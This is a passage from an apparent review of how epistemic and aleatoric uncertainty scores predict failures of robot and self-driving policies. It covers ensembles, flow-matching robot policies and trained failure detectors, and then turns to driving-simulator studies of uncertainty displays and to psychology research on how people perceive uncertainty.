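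When each run is scored by its highest value, longer runs tend to score higher because they have more chances to produce a high value. In Lee and Har's test on a real robot, a run counted as a failure if the robot had not finished within 35 planning steps, so failed runs could be longer than successful ones. If every success took 15 steps and every failure 35, a monitor that produced random numbers would reach an AUROC of 0.70. Comparisons between scores on the same runs are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute AUROC values.

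### Lane-keeping cars in a simulator

Michelmore and colleagues (2018 and 2020) applied Bayesian methods to networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands. Grewal and colleagues cite both papers as attempts to estimate the safety of such networks, and ran a larger comparison of monitors. They used DAVE-2, a small network design from NVIDIA that converts a front-camera image into a steering angle. The car drove at 30 miles per hour around closed tracks in the Udacity simulator, and leaving the track counted as a failure.

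The test set had 265 failures across more than 70 simulations, which fell into three groups. The first had severe changes of weather and light, such as night driving in snow. The second had milder rain, fog and snow. The third had sunny weather, but researchers had deliberately introduced mistakes into the design or training of the driving networks.

The epistemic score was the variance of the steering angles, either across an ensemble of networks or across repeated runs of one network with Monte Carlo dropout. Grewal and colleagues compared both versions of this score with two earlier monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle compresses each camera image, reconstructs it and measures the reconstruction error, which tends to be high for images unlike those in the training data. ThirdEye computes its score from attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most affect the network's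 output.

The table gives the share of failures each monitor caught, then the share of its warnings that were correct. Both figures are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Monitor | Severe weather | Milder weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
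| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |

Most monitors caught most failures, but they differed mainly in false alarms. In milder weather, about three in four warnings from dropout were false, compared with about one in eleven from the ensembles. SelfOracle missed many failures of the faulty networks because it checks only the images, and those showed an ordinary sunny road.

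Ensembles were also faster than dropout, the substitute that is supposed to need less computation. Five networks running in parallel took 2.5 milliseconds per image, while 32 dropout runs took 13.6. This advantage may not hold for much larger networks, since each of these was only about 4.7 megabytes.

The ensemble of 50 caught all failures one second ahead, 99 percent two seconds ahead, and 84 percent three seconds ahead. In milder weather, it caught only 70 percent three seconds ahead. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 40 metres in three seconds. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier simulator work in which that was enough to avoid a failure, but they did not test whether a person who was looking elsewhere could take over in time.

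A manufacturer should expect worse results than Grewal and colleagues reported, because they reported each monitor at the threshold that worked best on the test failures and selected the best ensembles from 30 candidates in the same way. One passage of the paper also describes the false alarms as coming from normal drives, while another describes them as coming from the abnormal conditions. The precision figures are therefore more useful for ranking the monitors than for predicting how often a driver would hear a false alarm.

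The recordings came from earlier work in which other networks drove the car. Grewal and colleagues trained their own fault-free networks to compute the uncertainty scores. In the tests with faulty networks, the ensemble therefore seems to have measured how uncertain fault-free networks were about the same images, not how uncertain the driving network was.

The experiment's main limitation is that it has no aleatoric score. The networks output a steering angle without a variance, so the study shows that disagreement between networks can predict failures, but not that it predicts them better than aleatoric uncertainty would. The result also applies only to one small design that follows an empty lane, a much simpler task than city driving.

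### Robots that follow written instructions

More recent experiments use vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the box", and output a short sequence of arm and gripper movements. Robot researchers call such a controller a policy.

Many of these policies use flow matching. They start from random numbers and change them step by step, following a learned "velocity field", until the numbers describe a movement. Different starting numbers can lead to different movements in the same scene, which is useful when people demonstrated a task in several ways, such as picking up a cup by the handle or by the rim.

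The spread of these sampled movements is the usual aleatoric score, but the label is only approximate. Lee and Har write that the spread primarily reflects aleatoric uncertainty, while *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) calls it the total uncertainty of the final action. *LM-X* (2026) trains a robot policy to predict its own variance with the kind of loss Kendall and Gal used, and cautions that the result does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. Movements may also spread widely in an unfamiliar scene because the training data did not determine what the policy should do there.

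Lee and Har compared the two kinds of uncertainty on the same 6,000 simulated runs of π0.5, a flow-matching policy. The tasks came from LIBERO-PRO, a collection of household tasks with moved objects, altered surroundings, or objects changed in colour, texture or size. For the epistemic score, Lee and Har made four copies of the policy with small random changes to its weights. They gave the original and the copies the same starting numbers and took the variance of the five resulting movements. For the aleatoric score, they kept the weights fixed, drew five sets of starting numbers and applied the same formula.

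A second aleatoric score, action conditional entropy, measures how widely the sampled gripper positions spread across cells in the space around the robot. The table shows how well each score separated failed from successful runs, as an AUROC averaged over the three kinds of change.

| Emphasis of the tasks | Epistemic: changed weights | Aleatoric: variance | Aleatoric: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
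| Spatial relationships | 0.910 | 0.871 | 0.856 |
| Different objects | 0.800 | 0.736 | 0.685 |
| Different goals | 0.886 | 0.813 | 0.914 |
| Long tasks | 0.867 | 0.835 | 0.915 |
| All | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.843 |

The epistemic score beat the variance of sampled movements in all twelve combinations of task group and change. This is fairly strong evidence in favour of epistemic uncertainty, because the two calculations differ only in what varies between the five movements. But the entropy score beat the epistemic score in six of the twelve. The two aleatoric scores in the table, variance and entropy, also differ by 0.10 for tasks with different goals, although both come from sampled movements of the same policy. So how a program summarises the samples can matter more than which kind of uncertainty it is supposed to measure.

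On average, the monitor based on changed weights gave its first warning 56 percent of the way through a detected failure. The monitor based on the variance of sampled movements did so at 49 percent, but the two averages leave out different sets of tasks. A supervisor can't work out from either figure how many seconds remained to intervene, because a robot may continue for some time after its decisive mistake.

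Lee and Har fine-tuned the policy to pick up a green cup with a real robot arm, then tested it with a black one. The policy succeeded in 30 runs and failed in 20. The epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.803 for the variance and 0.716 for the entropy of sampled movements. A novelty detector, trained to recognise the policy's internal features in successful green-cup runs, had the highest AUROC, 0.948. With so few runs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the order of the first three is uncertain.

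The epistemic score also depended on how much the researchers changed the weights. They chose the strength of the changes using a separate set of 20 successes and 10 failures with the green cup. The AUROC was 0.750 at the best setting, but 0.400, worse than guessing, when the changes were three times as strong. The method needs no further training of the policy, but in this test it needed some recorded failures for tuning.

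### Disagreement or a count of demonstrations

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure epistemic uncertainty with a small ensemble of separately trained policies. Each policy turns random numbers into a movement over a series of steps, and they compare the policies' velocity fields at each step. They weight the squared difference by s ÷ (1 − s), where s is 0 at the random start and 1 at the finished movement. The weight is 1 halfway through and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement counts most near the end of this process.

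They derive this weighting from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. For two exact flow models, the weighted sum over infinitely small steps equals the divergence between the movements they would produce. The average divergence over pairs of policies is an approximate upper bound on the mutual information, which is the epistemic estimate in the entropy split.

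Römer and colleagues report that this disagreement score was 8 percentage points more accurate overall at detecting failures than existing methods. They also warn that an unfamiliar input alone does not reliably predict failure, because large policies work in many new conditions.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tested the disagreement score and six others on the same policies and runs. Three of the six also measured disagreement between two policies. The other three were entropy-based scores of a single policy, which Keller and colleagues describe as mainly aleatoric. They added two scores of their own, which compare the internal features of a new scene with those of the training demonstrations. Both scores are near 0 for a familiar scene and near 1 for one far from all the demonstrations.

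The ten test tasks were long household tasks in simulation. For each, Keller and colleagues compared the average uncertainty with how often the policy failed. The rank correlation was 0.75 for the disagreement score of Römer and colleagues, 0.77 and 0.75 for the two new scores, and 0.43 for the entropy of sampled movements. The other two entropy-based scores had correlations slightly below zero.

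A simple count of the demonstrations for each task reached 0.82, and no score did better. Before additional training, the robot had been trained on demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70 to 88 percent of runs on those three and almost always failed the other seven. Any score that separated the seven untrained tasks from the other three would therefore have seemed to predict failure very well.

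The scores were much worse at predicting which runs of the same task would fail. After ten rounds of extra training, the AUROC was 0.55 for the disagreement score, 0.61 for the better of the new scores, and close to or below 0.5 for the entropy-based ones. The AUROC rose to 0.75 for disagreement and 0.79 for the better new score when Keller and colleagues altered the scene, the instruction or the camera images, which made some runs much less familiar than others.

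Keller and colleagues computed these scores from the opening scene, before the robot moved. Their results therefore concern whether the robot should start a task without help, and do not show whether a monitor would interrupt it in time. In a separate test, the scores rose when something changed during a run, but the researchers did not measure how early the scores would warn of a failure.

They also measured something close to the human advantage, using a better-trained policy in place of the person. With the wrist camera blacked out, this substitute supervisor succeeded in 50 percent of runs and the original policy in none. With a strongly reworded instruction, the rates were 58 and 13 percent. But when an object hid most of the target, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the original policy. Moving the main camera harmed both about equally, so handing over control because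 the camera had moved would have gained almost nothing, even though the scores detected the change well.

Handing over the most uncertain cases still helped on average. Ranking cases by disagreement scored 0.48 and ranking them by the entropy of sampled movements scored 0.29, on a scale where 0 is a random choice of cases and 1 is a perfect choice made in hindsight. The other two entropy-based scores were slightly worse than random. But the supervisor had learned from demonstrations of all ten tasks, so it was strongest where the original policy lacked training. A human operator who saw only the robot's own images might not have the same strengths.

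### The mix of failures in the test

Some robot failures come from gaps in training, and others happen in familiar situations where the outcome varies. For example, a cup may slip from the gripper on one attempt but not the next, although the scene looks the same.

In a hypothetical example, two monitors give the same number of false alarms. The epistemic monitor catches 90 percent of failures in unfamiliar situations and 20 percent of those in familiar but noisy ones. The aleatoric monitor catches 40 percent and 80 percent, respectively.

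| Test with 100 failures | Caught by epistemic monitor | Caught by aleatoric monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 80 unfamiliar, 20 noisy | 76 | 48 |
| 20 unfamiliar, 80 noisy | 34 | 72 |

The monitors are the same in both rows. The epistemic monitor does better whenever more than about 55 percent of the failures come from unfamiliar situations, so researchers' choice of test cases can determine the result, even if they don't intend it to.

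Keller and colleagues found that the main source of variation in success changed within ten rounds of extra training. Before the training, differences between tasks explained 71 to 76 percent of the variation. Afterward, when every task had some demonstrations, they explained only 27 to 37 percent, and differences between repeated runs of one policy from the same starting scene explained 44 percent. A score calculated from the starting scene cannot predict this variation between runs, because the scene is the same whether the robot succeeds or fails. On the scale for choosing which cases to hand over, the disagreement score fell from 0.63–0.65 to 0.31.

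The same change helps explain why an aleatoric score can appear to detect missing knowledge. Before the extra training, the policy's sampled movements varied more on the seven tasks it had never learned, and their entropy had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the lack of demonstrations. Once all the tasks had demonstrations, that correlation fell to 0.21, while the disagreement score's correlation was still 0.82. The entropy score had therefore predicted failure earlier partly because it indirectly reflected epistemic uncertainty.

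Lee and Har's average also depends on the mix. Much of the epistemic score's lead over the entropy score comes from one combination, in which the robot handles different objects in changed positions. The epistemic score's AUROC there was 0.640, and the entropy score's was 0.428. Without this combination, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.886 and 0.880.

In Grewal and colleagues' driving test, even the fog was an unfamiliar condition, because the networks were trained only on images taken in sunshine. A good result there doesn't show that the monitor would work in fog if the networks had been trained on thousands of foggy images. Such networks could still leave the road in fog, but the members of an ensemble might then agree on a poor steering angle.

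Few studies can show which kind predicts failure better. Two studies, one by Lee and Har and one by Keller and colleagues, compared epistemic and mainly aleatoric scores on the same runs, and Römer and colleagues included entropy-based scores in their comparison. The epistemic scores usually did better, but all three studies used robot arms, and much of their testing involved new tasks or changed scenes. None deliberately created many failures in familiar but noisy conditions and compared the two kinds of score on them. The results are reasonable evidence that epistemic scores detect gaps in training, but much weaker evidence that they would predict most failures of a mature product, which has presumably learned the common situations and fails more often for other reasons.

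### Learning from past failures

Some engineers would avoid choosing between the two kinds of uncertainty by training a detector directly on past failures. *SAFE* (2025) describes such a detector for vision-language-action models. At each step, a small network takes the policy's internal features as input and outputs a single failure score. It learns from recorded runs labeled as successes or failures, and nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. The idea came from observing that features from failing runs of different tasks lay close together, in what the paper calls a "failure zone".

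*SAFE* compares the detector with many other scores on four combinations of policy and simulated tasks. On tasks held back from the detector's training, its two versions had average AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. The best method based on distances between features reached 0.74, and the total variance of sampled movements reached 0.71. The probabilities that a policy assigns to its own outputs did worse, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62 for the two policies that provide them.

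The trained detector did not always do best. With the π0 policy on the LIBERO tasks, the variance of sampled movements had an AUROC of 0.75 on new tasks, slightly higher than either version of the detector. But the detector's AUROC fell less on new tasks than that of some rivals. In the SimplerEnv simulator, the AUROC of one distance score fell from 0.88 on known tasks to 0.53 on new ones, while that of the better version of the detector fell from 0.90 to 0.85.

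These results do not settle whether the detector is better than epistemic uncertainty, because the comparison includes neither an ensemble nor changed weights. It does include feature distances, but those also use recorded failures, since each score is the distance to successful runs minus the distance to failed ones. Lee and Har did not test any detector trained on failures, so neither study compares the two approaches on the same runs.

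Collecting failures is practical when a failure is a robot dropping a carrot, but much less practical when it is a car crash. The real-robot test in *SAFE* used 30 failed and 30 successful runs for each of 13 tasks. A car manufacturer would have to simulate most crashes, and the detector might not recognise kinds of failure that the simulator never produced. *SAFE* tested its detector on new tasks, but with the same robots and simulators used in training.

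Detecting a failure is also different from predicting one. In two examples on the real robot, the *SAFE* detector raised its alarm after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An operator can still restart the arm or pick up the object, but a driver who hears the alarm after the car has left its lane will find it much harder to recover.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) combines uncertainty scores with this kind of training. It uses π0-FAST, a policy that outputs movements as a sequence of tokens, the way a language model outputs text. Four measures are computed for each token: the entropy, the improbability of the chosen token, and separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small network takes all four series as input and determines at each step whether the robot should ask a person for help.

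The epistemic estimate depends on the size of the network's raw outputs, which Karli and colleagues treat as amounts of evidence. If two tokens have 10 units of evidence each, the estimate is 2 ÷ (11 + 11), or 0.09. If they have 1 unit each, it is 2 ÷ (2 + 2), or 0.50, even though each token has a probability of 50 percent in both cases. The numbers come from a single policy, so a confident error that ensemble members would share could also go unnoticed.

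Karli and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when to ask for help. The first used only a threshold on entropy. The second trained the small network with a label for every step, and the third trained it with only the outcome of the whole run.

| Method | Steps with a help request in failed runs | Steps with a help request in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold | 11.8% | 3.1% |
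| Trained on labelled steps | 47.2% | 4.7% |
| Trained on outcomes only | 10.5% | 0.8% |

The network trained on labelled steps asked for help far more often when the run was failing. It also made an average of 0.7 unnecessary requests per successful run, which an operator might accept from one robot but find tiresome with a dozen. Karli and colleagues say trained networks do better largely because they use the sequence of scores, while a fixed threshold on a single score ignores how uncertainty changes over time.

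*INSIGHT* measures both kinds of uncertainty at the same steps but combines them in one network, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Its better results could come from the extra scores, the labels or the use of the sequence. To find out, researchers could train the same network with one score removed at a time and compare the help requests.

### When total uncertainty is enough

Total uncertainty is a simpler alternative that needs no labelled failures. In theory, it suits tasks such as steering, where a large error can take the car off the road whatever its source. If the networks' predictions are well calibrated, the total variance is the expected squared error of their average steering angle. On still images, too, most uncertainty scores predicted errors about equally well.

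It is harder to set an alarm on total uncertainty when a robot has several good options. Suppose a robot can pick up a familiar cup by the handle or the rim. Its sampled movements have a variance of 100 (the aleatoric part), and changes to its weights add 1 (the epistemic part). For a strangely shaped cup, the two variances are 4 and 30. The totals are 101 for the familiar cup and 34 for the strange one, so an alarm on the total that sounds for the strange cup also sounds for the familiar one, where the variance is harmless. An alarm on the epistemic part can be set between 1 and 30, so that it sounds only for the strange cup.

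Lee and Har give the formula for the total variance but test its two sources only separately, so their 6,000 runs do not show whether the sum would have predicted failure better than either part. A designer could compute both parts and their sum from such recordings with little extra work. If the spread of sampled movements is as wide in successful runs as in failed ones, adding it to the epistemic score will mostly add false alarms. If it is wider before failures, as it may well be for a car steering through heavy rain, the supervisor will miss out on some warnings when it is left out.

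## Driving simulator studies: what one combined signal tells the driver

A score that predicts failure is useful only if the driver notices it and responds well. Researchers study this in driving simulators, where they can make the automation fail without hurting anyone. Most researchers show drivers a single signal for the automation's overall uncertainty. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024), for example, defines uncertainty as the automation's reliability or confidence in mastering the current driving situation, which covers both gaps in training and noisy inputs.

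### A heartbeat that speeds up in fog

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, tested such a signal on 34 drivers in a mock-up of a Land Rover. The car drove itself along a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes while the driver searched for target shapes on a tablet fixed to the centre console. One group, but not the control group, also had a display behind the steering wheel that showed a stylised heartbeat and a rate in beats per minute.

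The heart rate depended only on the simulated fog. It was 50 beats per minute when drivers could see about 1,000 metres and rose in steps to 140 when they could see about 90 metres. The experimenters scripted these changes without using a driving network or estimator. Kunze and colleagues chose fog because its droplets scatter the pulses of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and because people new to automated cars would accept it as a reason for uncertainty.

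The automation failed once, after 40 seconds at the highest heart rate. A takeover request sounded 7 seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing on the right. Drivers with the display handled this better, with an average minimum time to collision of 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 without it. Minimum time to collision is how close, in seconds, the car came to hitting something at its current speed. The difference of 1.1 seconds has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.1 seconds, so the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

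Drivers with the display also swerved less sharply, but they did not react significantly faster. They first touched the controls after an average of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.4 in the control group. Their advantage therefore seems to come from what they already knew when the request sounded. Halfway through the drive, the experimenters had frozen the simulation, blanked the screens and asked about the surrounding traffic. Drivers with the display gave more correct answers.

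The eye-tracking results are consistent with this. When the fog thickened before the failure, drivers with the display increased the share of time they spent looking at the road by 22 percentage points and looked at the tablet correspondingly less. The control group's gaze hardly changed in the same fog. Drivers' reported trust in the system varied with visibility only in the group with the display.

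The display probably worked because the drivers who had been watching the road knew about the passing car and were ready when the stopped vehicle came out of the fog. It can't have worked by drawing attention to the stopped vehicle itself, which was still hidden when the request sounded. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 219 metres in 7 seconds, and the drivers could see only about 90 metres.

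The display also had drawbacks. In the moments before the request, drivers spent 12 percent of their time looking at the display rather than the road. They completed fewer searches on the tablet than the control group, even when the heart rate was at its lowest. They also reported more effort, the only item on the workload questionnaire that differed significantly between the groups. They particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes, and Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would do so for long if the car drove safely.

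The study doesn't show how closely drivers need to follow the displayed number. They may have learned from the display that the car has trouble in fog, and then reacted to the fog itself. If so, one sentence in the briefing might have had much of the same effect as the display. All participants also drove through the same sequence of fog, so the effects of fog can't be fully separated from those of time spent driving.

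Kunze and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar signals. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a schematic uncertain face in unclear situations, which increased the time to collision. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars, and drivers who saw them looked away from the road for longer but took over faster than drivers who did not. A combined signal can thus raise or lower drivers' attention, and either change can be sensible if the signal is accurate.

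### Peripheral signals and separate icons

To make checking easier, Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, replaced the heartbeat display with a strip of light on the centre console and vibrations in the seat. Drivers could notice the changes without looking directly at them. The new display needed fewer glances and less effort than the heartbeat display, and the benefits for takeovers remained. The experimenters again scripted the signal and varied only the fog. Variations in the drivers' own heartbeats suggested that high readings were stressful, but some electrodes came loose when drivers reached for the wheel, and Kunze advises caution with this result.

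In another of Kunze's experiments, twenty drivers each completed two drives of about ten minutes, one with a single icon for the whole system and one with separate icons for steering and speed control. An icon turned from blue to red and shook when uncertainty was high. The experimenters scripted the uncertainty here too, with fading lane markings as the reason for uncertain steering and fog as the reason for uncertain speed control.

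In each drive the automation failed without a takeover request, 4 seconds before a collision with the vehicle ahead. It failed either to steer into a curve or to brake on a straight road. The separate icons made no significant difference. On the straight road, the minimum time to collision averaged 2.25 seconds with one icon and 2.28 with two. In the curve, it averaged 1.20 seconds with one icon and 1.39 with two, a difference that could easily be chance with ten drivers in each condition.

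With either display, 14 of 20 drivers both steered and used a pedal. The data therefore do not support some participants' worry that a driver who sees a red steering wheel might take over the steering and forget the brakes. Ten participants preferred two icons, eight preferred one, and two were undecided. Those who preferred one often considered the extra detail unnecessary.

The null result is weak evidence against separate signals. The sample was small, and the participants were probably watching the road anyway, because they had been told to monitor the car and had no tablet to distract them. *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, the published version by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, reports that less experienced drivers benefited most. The analysis in Kunze's thesis does not confirm this. It found no significant effect of experience on takeovers in general,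 and did not test whether experience changed the effect of the icons.

Dividing uncertainty between steering and speed control is also different from dividing it into epistemic and aleatoric. A red steering wheel shows the driver that steering is in doubt, but not why. It would look the same for worn lane markings, which are familiar but hard to see (aleatoric), and for a freshly painted junction layout that was not in the network's training data (epistemic). Kunze's thesis mentions the two kinds of uncertainty in its literature review, but its experiments do not use them.

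### An early alert before the takeover request

Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, studied a simpler signal, an alert that prepares the driver for a takeover request. This is Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze of the heartbeat study. Sixty people took part online in simulated scenarios that varied the traffic, the distracting task and whether the alert appeared. The researchers set these conditions themselves, so the results concern the value of an early warning rather than the accuracy of an uncertainty estimate.

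Participants rated the scenarios with the alert higher for preparedness, notice time and the effectiveness of the alerts. They also understood the reason for the request better. Without the alert, their trust, fatigue and stress made more difference. The alert made it only modestly easier to switch from a distracting task.

These are largely opinions, and *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a paper on how cars should take account of the driver's state, warns that people who rate takeover information more highly do not necessarily do better on objective measures of situation awareness. Online participants also have no real steering wheel to use. The heartbeat study is stronger evidence on this point, because it recorded where drivers looked and how close the car came to a collision.

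### Failures that come without a warning

An uncertainty display cannot help if the automation misses a hazard and its uncertainty stays low. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied such silent failures with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. The simulated car had partial automation, which requires the driver to watch the road at all times. Each driver met six hazards that the automation did not respond to. Three were in plain view, such as roadworks, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle.

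Wang and colleagues drew graphics over the drivers' view of the road and did not use an uncertainty signal. They left out the numerical confidence score to avoid overloading the drivers. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The researchers scripted the display by driving the route themselves, recording it and adding the graphics frame by frame. To show a failure, they omitted the box around the hazard or drew the path straight through it.

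A missing box is more specific than a warning light. If every pedestrian has a blue box except the one stepping off the kerb, the driver knows both that something is wrong and where. But the driver has to see the pedestrian and notice that the box is missing, while a light can attract the attention of a driver who is looking elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues found that the boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by about 0.6 points on a scale up to 7. Showing the path as well as the boxes cancelled most of this gain, perhaps because it cluttered the view. Drivers who reported more awareness were more likely to take over in time. Apart from this indirect effect through awareness, the graphics had no significant effect on successful takeovers.

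The link is less certain than it appears because drivers rated their awareness after each event. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may remember being more alert than someone who has just hit one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. The hazard's visibility had a larger and more direct effect. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start than when something hid it.

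The path also raised trust from an overall average of 46, by 16 points when shown alone and by 21 when shown with the boxes. The automation did not respond to any of the six hazards in these drives. Information that makes a system easier to understand can therefore make people trust it more even when it is failing.

### How a combined signal can mislead

None of these studies appears to have generated the signal with an estimator running on a driving network. The experimenters decided when the signal would rise, and where it represented uncertainty, it usually rose in conditions that make a scene hard to sense. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review, lists other studies with similar triggers, including displays that indicated low sensor reliability or certainty in fog and rain, and a system that warned drivers when the car could not detect the lane lines. The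 experiments therefore show how people respond to a correct signal, mostly in bad visibility. Their responses to the errors of a real combined signal must largely be inferred.

One such error is that the signal rises in familiar but noisy conditions. A network trained on thousands of foggy images may have high uncertainty about the exact distance to the car ahead and still drive safely by keeping a large gap. A heartbeat tied to its total uncertainty would stay fast throughout a foggy commute, though the driver would gain little by taking over, as in the earlier fog example. After enough drives like this, drivers might start to ignore the display, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. None of the experiments lasted long enough to test this, because twenty minutes with one failure gives people little reason to stop believing a signal.

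A combined signal can also stay low in unfamiliar conditions. The networks in an ensemble may agree on the wrong answer, and then a separate epistemic signal would stay low too. In other cases, epistemic uncertainty is high but the total is still below the level it regularly reaches in rain or heavy traffic, so an alarm set above that level does not sound. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty could help only in the second situation.

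A low reading may do harm if it encourages the driver to look away. This is plausible because the drivers in the heartbeat study adjusted their trust to the display. But they did no more of the tablet task than the control group when the reading was low, and nobody faced a failure at a low reading. The experiments thus support the claim that people follow the signal, but they don't test whether drivers would be unprepared when it is wrong.

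Finally, a combined signal doesn't show the driver what to look for. In Kunze's experiments, drivers could look up and see that fog was the reason. The reason is less obvious when the same light comes on for a strip of sleeve behind a van and for a street sweeper in full view, which call for different responses. Wang and colleagues' results with boxes suggest that pointing to the problem helps, and Kunze's results with separate icons suggest that a vague pointer may not. No signal in these studies distinguished noise from unfamiliarity, so the studies can't show whether knowing the cause would improve a takeover.

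### An invented example with 110 warnings

The effect of combining the two kinds of uncertainty in one signal depends on how common each kind is. In an invented example, a car's combined signal flags 110 road segments in a month. Of these, 100 are noisy but familiar, and the automation fails in 2 of them (2 percent). The other 10 are unfamiliar, and it fails in 4 of them (40 percent).

A perfect epistemic signal would flag only the 10 unfamiliar segments. The benchmark experiments found that real epistemic estimators also respond to noise, so the table also includes an epistemic signal that flags half of the noisy segments by mistake.

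| Signal | Segments flagged | Followed by a failure | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 110 | 6 (5.5%) | 0 |
| Perfect epistemic | 10 | 4 (40%) | 2 |
| Epistemic with leakage | 60 | 5 (8.3%) | 1 |

With the combined signal, about 1 warning in 18 precedes a failure. With the perfect epistemic signal, 4 in 10 do, but it misses a third of the failures. It loses most of its advantage if it also flags some noisy segments, because these are much more common than unfamiliar ones. Even if it flagged only a tenth of the noisy segments, it would give 20 warnings, of which about 21 percent would precede a failure.

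The best signal depends on how the driver responds to it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a failure counts as a loss of 100 units and a handover as a loss of 2. A driver who takes over errs in 2 percent of the noisy segments, the same as the car, and in 3 percent of the unfamiliar ones. If the driver instead leaves the car in control and only watches the road, this counts as a loss of 0.2 units per segment and prevents half of the failures. Watching can help even where the driver is no better than the car, because the driver's judgement then supplements the car's instead of replacing it.

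| Signal | Total loss if the driver takes over | Total loss if the driver only watches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 |
| Combined | 450 | 322 |
| Perfect epistemic | 250 | 402 |
| Epistemic with leakage | 350 | 362 |

For takeovers, the perfect epistemic signal is clearly the best of the three and the combined signal the worst, though still better than nothing. For watching, the order of the three reverses, because looking up takes so little effort that the driver may as well do it for all 110 segments, and the epistemic signal gives no warning of the two failures in noisy segments.

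The heartbeat study tested something close to the right-hand column. Its drivers looked up from the tablet well before any takeover request, which appears to be why their takeovers were safer. No simulator study has tested the left-hand column by comparing takeovers prompted by a combined signal with those prompted by an epistemic one.

The result for watching also depends on how much attention the display requires. With these numbers, the combined signal is best only if the penalty for watching is less than 1 unit per segment. Drivers who had to keep checking the heartbeat complained about the effort. A light at the edge of their vision would therefore suit a combined signal better, because they can notice it without checking.

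## Experiments and surveys that tell people which kind of uncertainty it is

The drivers in the simulator studies never learned whether the car had met something unfamiliar or something hard to see. A few researchers have told people which kind of uncertainty they faced, but only in tasks without a moving vehicle. Psychologists had already found that people treat a gap in knowledge differently from chance, even without being taught the terms.

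### Knowledge and chance in everyday judgement

*Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) uses the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as an example. President Obama called whether bin Laden was there "a 55/45 situation". This uncertainty was epistemic, since bin Laden was either in the compound or not. How well the helicopters and troops would perform was closer to a matter of chance, because the same raid would have succeeded on some nights and failed on others.

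Even young children seem to notice the difference. Fox and Ülkümen describe an experiment in which children aged four to six guessed whether an orange or a green block would come out of a bag by placing trays under coloured doors. Before the draw, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had already drawn the block but kept it hidden, most put only one tray under their best guess. Adults would rather guess a die roll before the throw than after it. A rational person would have no preference, as in the earlier coin example.

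People dislike betting when they feel ignorant. Most would rather bet on a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour they choose. This suggests that people would be less willing to follow a machine's advice if told that its uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge than if told that it comes from chance. But the preference shrinks or disappears when separate groups each price a bet on one urn, so people may need to see both kinds of uncertainty side by side before they treat them differently.

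People also give more extreme probabilities for facts than for future events. In one study that Fox and Ülkümen review, participants claimed complete certainty more than 15 times as often for general knowledge questions as for basketball games. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* expresses this as a formula in which the odds a person gives equal the ratio of the evidence raised to a power k, and predicts a larger k when the uncertainty seems epistemic. If the evidence favours one answer by 2 to 1, a person gives that answer a probability of 67 percent when k is 1 and 80 percent when k is 2.

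The distinction also appears in ordinary speech. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from two years of the *New York Times*. Words such as "chance" and "likely" appeared in 71 percent of statements about the future but only about 45 percent of those about the past or present, where "sure", "confident" and "certain" were more common. Listeners also draw the distinction. When one poker player says he is 70 percent sure he will win and another says there is a 70 percent chance he will win, people tend to think the first has his own skill in mind.

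The wording also affects which evidence people use. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students whether a friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before. The students knew how often Tom wore a cap and had either a vague or a clearer impression of having seen it. Those who completed the sentence "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, while those who completed "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to Tom's habits. A car display that read "70% sure: pedestrian" might lead a driver to think about the object in view, while "70% chance of a pedestrian" might lead the driver to think about how often pedestrians appear on that road. Nobody in these studies was driving, so the effect may not carry over to drivers.

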